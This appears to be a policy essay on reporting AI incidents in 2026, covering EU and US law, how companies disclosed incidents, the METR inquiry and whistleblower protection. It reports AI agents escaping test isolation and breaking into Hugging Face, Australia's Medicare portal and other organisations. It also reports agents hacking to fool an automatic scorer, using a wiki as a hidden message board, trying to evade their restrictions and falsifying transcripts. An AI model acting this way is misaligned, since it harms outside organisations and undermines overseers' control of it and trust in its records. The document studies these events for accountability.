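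In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission needed to ask for a count even though, as Virkkunen confirmed, the companies had been sending incident reports.

She said the Commission lacked a full picture because it had learned of some cases from the press and because the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes her making the second point about the wider industry.

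A request for information can be a simple letter or a formal decision. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the public didn't know in October which kind OpenAI and Anthropic had received, and the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

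In an open letter that Uuk describes, signatories including two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as how much computing power they use and how their models perform in tests. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office can currently compare OpenAI's answers with Hugging Face's account of the breach, but it has no second account of an incident that happened entirely inside OpenAI.

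### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

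The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to keep its test isolated from the internet, but the agents reached real systems. No court has settled whether the developer's plan or the result determines if such a test is exempt. If only the plan matters, a company stays exempt even when its safeguards fail, but if the result matters, a test can start out exempt and come under the law when an agent escapes. The second reading better serves the purpose of incident reporting, but it makes it harder for developers to know their duties in advance.

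Even if the Act applies, the breach has to count as a "serious incident". According to DLA Piper (2025), the term covers events that "directly or indirectly" lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

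This threshold is lower than the American one because it includes indirect harm and doesn't require a billion dollars in damage. But it still requires some harm, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face breach qualifies. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future breaches may not be.

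OpenAI's report therefore doesn't show that the law required the company to report. The company had an interest in good relations with a regulator that was about to gain enforcement powers, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. An agent that escaped without damaging anything outside the company would be a harder test of the law, because the developer would have less reason to report it voluntarily.

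### Arguments for a lower threshold

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. Deception would be enough to require a report, but the regulator would not have to prove deception first.

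They also want the laws to cover models that only the developer's staff use. These models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, especially during tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

Under a broad definition, engineers may find "unexpected behaviour" as hard to recognise as hospital staff found reportable harm. A list of concrete events would be easier to follow. For example, the law could require a developer to report whenever an agent reaches a computer outside its test environment. The Hugging Face breach would meet that description, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone.

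Requiring more reports would be of limited use if they contained only a date and a summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions a useful report should answer, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice and whether there were earlier warnings. They recommend giving regulators the power to investigate, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident. They would also let an agency revise the list of reportable events, since repeated reports of a well-understood failure become less informative.

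### Cost, confidentiality and testing

Writing the extra reports need not take much staff time. If OpenAI had spent 20 hours on a short notice for each of 80 losses of control, it would have spent 1,600 hours, less than one employee's working year. Finding the incidents would probably take more work. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents. A regulator would also need enough staff to read the reports.

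A law could limit the burden of reporting by requiring a simple notice at first and a full report later, or only if officials asked for one. Less urgent incidents could go into a periodic report. Arnold and Llerena think a slower timetable may be acceptable even for events like the Hugging Face breach, so that the company can first focus on stopping the damage. But delay is risky if the same weakness threatens other companies or if logs might be deleted in the meantime.

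Confidentiality justifies limiting who sees a report, as with an operator's other records, but it doesn't justify having no report. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker repeat the method. Arnold and Llerena would allow regulators to share the details with people who can act on them while protecting confidential material. Some state laws prevent such sharing by restricting what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so a US agency could in principle learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

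The most serious objection to reporting duties is that companies may test less, just as fines can discourage firms from investigating their own pollution. If a developer must report only what its risk assessment uncovers, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it can report less by skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum requirements for testing. They also suggest that companies could combine incidents into anonymous reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. Minimum requirements seem more dependable, because anonymity offers little protection when there are so few frontier developers. A regulator could also state that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as the Commission already does for serious incidents, according to act legal.

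These objections support keeping the first notice short and protecting its contents, but not waiting for an injury before requiring it. A developer that fears the consequences of testing also has reason to fear consequences after someone is hurt.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This requirement could cover incidents that the state laws miss, but a developer might still argue that an agent had made a mistake rather than tried to evade oversight.

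Another proposal would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary of commerce could ask them for evidence of their precautions. Officials might learn about incidents from this evidence, but they would have to ask for it, whereas a reporting duty requires companies to disclose incidents without being asked.

A leaked draft of federal legislation would reportedly override the states' reporting laws. Developers would benefit from one definition and one deadline, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government is often better placed than a state to handle national security threats. But if Congress removed the state duties without creating a federal one, developers would be left mainly with rules written for investors, consumers and victims of data breaches. According to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises, the Democrats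 won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The draft's prospects may therefore have changed.

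## How AI companies disclosed the incidents of 2026

Few of the incidents of 2026 clearly met a legal reporting threshold, so AI companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. The table covers four developers, and several of the dates are unknown.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the company knew | When those affected learned | When authorities learned | When the public learned |
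|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own systems | European Commission: before OpenAI's announcement, date unknown. FBI: from Hugging Face, by 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, searching old records | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |
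| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Outside researchers and OpenAI, order unknown | Probably August or earlier | Unknown | European Commission: date unknown | 4 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching old records | Late July | Unknown | European Commission: before the public, date unknown | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but by 30 November |
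| Meta: any incidents in an industry survey | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | May, only within a total for several companies |

### Hugging Face disclosed the attack first

In July, OpenAI tested agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give the order of events:

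- 8 July: agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart start exchanging messages.
- 11 to 13 July: about 700 of them attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack has affected its own data.
- 19 July: a monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
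- 21 July: OpenAI announces this publicly.

On 17 July, OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims. It later said that its agents were also breaking into parts of the company's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's logs. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI might eventually have discovered the attack without help, since its own tool raised the alert of 19 July. But that was six days after the attack ended, and Hugging Face's announcement had by then given OpenAI's staff a reason to look. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

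Outsiders can also check more of Hugging Face's technical account than of OpenAI's. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, includes code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's 37-page report of 26 August is almost all text and, as Forlini points out, omits the instructions the agents received.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told the US government before it told the public. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House cyber office and OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by 23 July.

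### The Medicare portal

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations that its agents had affected. In June, it had given an internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, when it should have used published statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

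Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September.

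OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, a total of 83 days in either American or Australian time. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 because it mixes dates from the two time zones. A legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have cut the total to about 57 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the time before discovery.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused some of the delay. But OpenAI had also missed an easier chance to disclose the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and nobody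 raised it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI's statement of 28 September, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this after the email, but the first notice was still wrong on a point Services Australia needed to know, because the agency would have less reason to change its passwords if it believed they were safe.

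Even so, OpenAI reported a breach it could probably have hidden. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has asked investigators to find out why the government's systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

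In the reporting inequality, the chance of exposure, p, looks close to zero and the cost of reporting looks high. A purely profit-seeking operator would therefore have stayed silent. The company may have reported because it thought it should. It may also have judged p to be higher than the Australians did, since after July many people inside and outside OpenAI were looking for incidents of this kind.

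OpenAI's statement describes activity of varying seriousness at three other Australian bodies. At a state crime-statistics office, the model obtained configuration details and operational logs through a public mapping tool. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether the information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. These cases add between zero and three incidents to the count, depending on how one defines an incident.

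### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

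The public learned of the wiki incident on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and hidden it while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026) describes Reuters' evidence that OpenAI already knew as strong but circumstantial, supported by anonymous employees.

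OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki episode as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it, and had thought it similar to cases it had already shared. Hugging Face, by contrast, went through the procedure for security incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also reports that a spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

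The distinction is hard to defend if agents were probing the site for security flaws. It also gives an auditor reason to ask for records from outside the security team. An operator that searches only its security files will honestly report finding nothing, even when another team has a file on the same event.

A spokesperson for the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission first learned of the incident from the company or from the press.

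### Anthropic's search of past tests

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The test environments should have been isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Claude got in through weak passwords and access points that required no login, according to Hardwareluxx. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the faulty tests back to April.

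Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. This was soon after Anthropic started looking for them, but some of the faulty tests had gone unnoticed for months. As Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* points out, Anthropic found the incidents by auditing old runs, not through automatic detection.

The search comes closest to giving a rate for any of these incidents, because it counted runs as well as breaches. It found three breaches in 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate understates the risk that an agent breaks out when it can, because it includes runs in properly isolated environments, where the model had no chance to reach a real organisation. If, for illustration, only 1,400 of the runs had a working internet connection, the rate among them would be about one in 470.

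The count also doesn't show how many breaches the search missed. The search seems to have missed at least one kind of event. The Claude model that filed visa applications on a State Department website filed some of them in May, before the search, but the three incidents Anthropic announced all involved companies. Perhaps those runs were not among the 140,000, or perhaps filling in a public form did not look like a break-in.

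An auditor could measure the miss rate by planting copies of known breaches among the transcripts. Suppose the search found 12 of 20 planted cases. If real breaches were equally easy to spot, the three real ones it found would imply about five in total.

Anthropic later ran a much larger search for activity on Australian government sites. Its head of safeguards told the October hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found nothing like the Medicare breach, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is better evidence than a company's statement that it knows of no incidents, since a company that never looked could truthfully say the same, but it still relies on Anthropic's search of its own records.

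### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies privately before then, which would have given them what they most needed. But other developers could not check their own tests for the same problem until they heard about it. Anthropic, for example, checked its tests after OpenAI's announcement.

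Such a confirmation is also weak evidence that a company is generally open about incidents. By the time a reporter asks, the incident is almost certain to become public, and confirming it does the company little more harm than refusing to comment. The case shows how Google responds when a newspaper already has the story, but not how many other incidents remain unknown to the press.

There is even less public evidence about Meta. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a survey of risks from AI agents used inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but doesn't give a count for each company. Some of the companies may have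 agreed to take part because the results were pooled, but pooling also prevents outsiders from knowing how many of the incidents, if any, happened at Meta, or when.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

At OpenAI's request, METR also led the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators had better evidence than most outsiders get, but OpenAI, the company being audited, set nearly all the terms.

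The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added. The questions did not cover the misuse of message boards in training since May, the later break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of its safeguards, or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report.

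The evidence improved as the inquiry went on. For the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Some were duplicates, and the total came to about 1,300. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after two days, as first planned, the findings would have rested on a sample the company had selected.

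To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimate that the set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack. The method is the same as comparing employers' injury reports with hospital records, except that OpenAI held both records. The agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, although METR found only small-scale cases.

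Three people could not read all the material themselves. A transcript of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) contains about 750,000 words. If every transcript had been that length, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. Many were several times longer. The researchers therefore used AI agents to read the transcripts and pick out passages for people to check. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

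METR reported that the AI readers made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and that they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR did not notice the readers lying, but was not confident that it would have. Using another company's model as a second reader would have been an obvious check, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts outside the company or allow a rival's model inside.

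Despite these limits, the inquiry corrected the public account. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Locking up the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

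### Would compulsory access be better?

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It admits in a footnote that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. The researchers stand by their substantive conclusions.

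METR deserves credit for the admission. Changing who paid the auditor, as the Gujarat reform did, would not have removed the conflict of interest it describes. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been sharper.

The Decoder summarises what METR itself thinks a full investigation needs. The table compares that list with what it had at OpenAI.

| What a full investigation needs | What the researchers had |
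|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that led the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |
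| A judgment on whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |

METR would want this work to establish how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It thinks this could take weeks or months. The inquiry at OpenAI had the kinds of evidence that a level 2 audit would have under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, namely log samples and interviews, but it had far less time than even a level 1 audit would have.

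Critics of voluntary arrangements start from the harm to outsiders. One critic quoted by The National compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product eats through its container and spills into the town. He said nobody would admire the chemistry, and people would demand transparency and accountability. Such a company would not normally choose the inspectors' questions. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to give regulators investigative powers follows the same logic. An investigator with those powers could have asked about May, or about OpenAI's planned fixes, without permission.

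The best argument for voluntary access is that OpenAI gave the researchers more than it had promised. It invited them back twice, raised the limits on their use of its models tenfold and found staff to answer their questions during a crisis. A company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the demand specifies, after its lawyers have reviewed it. But a legal right of entry does not stop a company from volunteering more, and it also covers companies that may never invite researchers in. Even at OpenAI, the researchers could not use the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted after the attack and said its own researchers could not use either. A regulator could at least have ordered OpenAI to make it available under supervision.

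### The companies' reasons for delay

Kwon told the Australian hearing that the notice was late because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon also said that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to their technical counterparts instead of to ministers.

The first reason explains some of the delay, because working out what an agent did weeks earlier takes time. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Yet after at least 29 days of further work, its notice was five paragraphs long and wrong about the credentials. A one-line warning in August would have let Services Australia close the hole and preserve its own logs, which might have contained information missing from OpenAI's records.

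The second reason is plausible for the choice of inbox, but not for the weeks before the email. Google's reasons for waiting are unknown.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and again at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Kwon told the committee the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, that it monitored models in training in real time, that its search of old tests would go back to November 2025, and that it would support mandatory reporting.

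One early sign of change came in the week before the hearing, when OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a sixth Australian government site, which may be the same case, but it is a blog and weak evidence. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny in Australia that week, so we can infer little from the episode about how fast it would report in a country where it was not under such scrutiny.

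### Why these cases give no under-reporting rate

More information came out after October, much of it about older events. The documents on the Medicare breach appeared on 23 November, the same month as California's complaint, and Fischer and Presta described Google's case on the 30th. Together with the earlier disclosures, they leave four totals that might seem to allow a calculation:

| Total | What it counts |
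|---|---|
| 44 | Incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, in METR's May survey of several companies |
| 3 | Breaches that Anthropic found in more than 140,000 test runs |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had told about incidents by October |
| More than 80 | Losses of control during testing that OpenAI admitted, according to California |

These figures count different things, so a ratio between them would be meaningless. A single loss of control can affect dozens of organisations, or none outside the company. Most of the 100 organisations have not been named publicly, but OpenAI did tell them, so their cases are not unreported.

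Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between independent lists, would not work either. The published totals have no names or dates to match, and the companies' lists are not independent, because Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. A list compiled outside the companies would have missed the Medicare breach, because Services Australia did not know about it until it read its email.

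The rate of under-reporting also depends on which incidents a company should have reported. The companies may have reported everything California's threshold required, which would make the rate zero. Arnold and Llerena's broader proposal would have required more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, so the rate could be very high by that standard.

The German wiki incident comes closest to allowing a measurement, because the site kept its own public record of every edit. A regulator could ask OpenAI for its list of the agents involved and compare it with the 3,103 that outside researchers identified, which would show how much of this incident the company's records had captured. Only OpenAI's staff, some of whom had already talked to Reuters about the wiki, could say how many other incidents the company knew about and had not mentioned.

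## Employees and other insiders as a source of reports

Insiders can say what a company's leaders knew, as OpenAI employees did about the German wiki. They can also reveal incidents that left no trace outside the company, such as when the brokerage agent read client orders.

### How corporate fraud comes to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. No single group exposed most of them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many, although checking a company's accounts is not formally their job. Employees came forward more often where US law pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and these rewards did not seem to attract more frivolous lawsuits.

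The sample leaves out smaller companies and frauds that stayed hidden, which the same authors later estimated to be about two-thirds of the total. It may also understate the role of employees, because when an employee secretly tips off a journalist, the journalist is credited with exposing the fraud.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Tips have repeatedly been the most common way these frauds were discovered, and employees have been the largest source of tips. But the members choose which cases to describe, and in most of them an employee was stealing from the employer. A company wants to receive tips about theft from itself, but it may not want to receive a tip that its AI agent has broken into someone else's computers.

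Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied the records of a large firm that runs reporting hotlines for US public companies. Companies whose staff filed more internal reports later faced fewer significant lawsuits and paid less in settlements.

An early report can give managers time to fix a problem before anyone sues, which would explain the result. However, well-run companies may have both employees who are more willing to speak up and fewer lawsuits, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. It also leaves out private companies, companies without such a hotline, and concerns that staff raised only in conversation. Still, it gives regulators a reason not to assume that an AI company with few internal reports is safe.

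### How an internal channel works and fails

Suppose the brokerage's engineer uses the internal channel on the twelfth day. Someone has to receive her report, decide whether it deserves an investigation, and get the agent's log before a routine clean-up deletes it. That person then has to persuade somebody with enough authority to switch the agent off.

If the report goes to the manager who approved the setting, it will probably go no further. Reports more often go to the legal department, whose job is to defend the company. A lawyer there may see the report first as evidence that a future opponent could use, and may advise the engineer to put nothing more in writing. A board committee or an outside firm has less reason to suppress the report, but it will still need the company's staff to find the records.

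Anonymity protects people less in small teams. If an engineer anonymously reports a setting that only four people could have seen, the manager has four suspects, and may be able to rule out three of them because they were on holiday. The engineer could leave out the date and the name of the setting, but then the investigator would not know which part of the log to read.

An insider who reports a problem needs to hear what happened to her report. Without feedback, she can't tell whether the investigation is slow or has been suppressed. She may give up when she should persist, or go to the regulator about a problem the firm has already fixed. A good channel therefore lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages.

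Fear of retaliation can stop an employee from reporting a problem at all. Suppose she would lose $1 million in shares if the firm dismissed her, and she thinks there is a 20% chance it would do so if she reported the problem. Her expected loss from reporting is $200,000, before any legal fees, while silence costs her almost nothing. The firm might gain by learning of the problem early, but she would bear the expected loss.

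### Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was about to publish one in late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Anthropic had already made commitments on some of the same points in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table uses the October 2024 version of that framework and Transformer's criticisms of OpenAI's policy.

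| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic's 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Channels run through the legal team | The officer in charge of the framework, or board members if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | An anonymous hotline | Staff may report anonymously |
| Follow-up | No commitment to publish figures on reports and their outcomes | The officer tells the board about serious confirmed breaches |
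| Retaliation | Little detail on specific protections | A commitment to protect people who report |

Anthropic had a better arrangement for receiving reports, because staff could bypass an officer who was accused. But it covered only breaches of the framework, and the officer was still a company employee. Transformer points out that OpenAI's legal team would also have to respond on the company's behalf, which creates a serious conflict of interest. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and they could lose large future payouts, so a general promise may not reassure them.

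Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. These figures would let outsiders see whether staff use the reporting channel, though a low number could mean either that there are few problems or that employees are afraid to report them. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he did not name sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

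### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its conduct creates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update the person who made the report.

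Transformer notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly than SB 53 does and set a lower bar for the information it protected. Under SB 53, a software engineer who sees a dangerous setting may have less protection than a colleague on the risk team who hasn't seen it.

In Europe, the AI Office has a secure inbox for people who work with the providers it supervises, including contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that they can report in any EU language, track their report and answer questions without revealing who they are. The AI Office also takes complaints from the public and from companies that build on someone else's model, but these complaints can't be anonymous. Even when an insider's report is anonymous, the employer may be able to work out who knew the facts in it.

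New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal and invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct. According to Mondaq, her office cites laws on data security and hacking, and will be able to use the state's RAISE Act from 2027. Workers can report unsafe conduct even if it is legal, but the office can take a company to court only for breaking a law.

The pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers across the country six years to bring a claim. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried and failed to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. According to Legal 500, the bill offers whistleblowers no financial reward. Some could receive one under the existing False Claims Act, but only if the government recovers money. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's results suggest that the lack of a reward will keep some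 people from reporting.

### When dangerous conduct breaks no law

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of rules, so they work badly where few rules exist. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite *The New York Times*.

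If the account is accurate, the employees were right about the weakness, but they might have struggled to name a law that required better monitoring. To rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger, they would have had to link the poor monitoring to a catastrophic risk, and even the attack that followed fell far below that level.

California now argues that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful under much older and broader rules. The state calls the conduct a public nuisance and a breach of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court may agree, but an employee deciding whether to speak in the spring of 2026 couldn't have known that.

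The federal bill would narrow the gap. It covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, as well as breaches of federal law. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has happened. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as a specific danger. As with incident reports, a list of concrete events would give more certainty.

Companies reasonably worry that if any disagreement about risk counted as whistleblowing, staff could release trade secrets whenever they were overruled. Protecting reports to a regulator limits this danger more than protecting reports to the press, because a regulator can keep the details confidential.

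### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He has also said the company told him that a memo he had written about its security was the reason it fired him rather than warning him, but outsiders have only his account of that conversation.

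The news site Vox reported the following month that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would release former staff from these promises.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

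Then, in July, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports. A letter to the company, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, included questions about who received reports from its internal channels and whether it followed the practices it required of its suppliers, which had to ban retaliation and provide such channels. OpenAI published its policy a few months later, so public embarrassment seems to have changed its practices before any law required it to.

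### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

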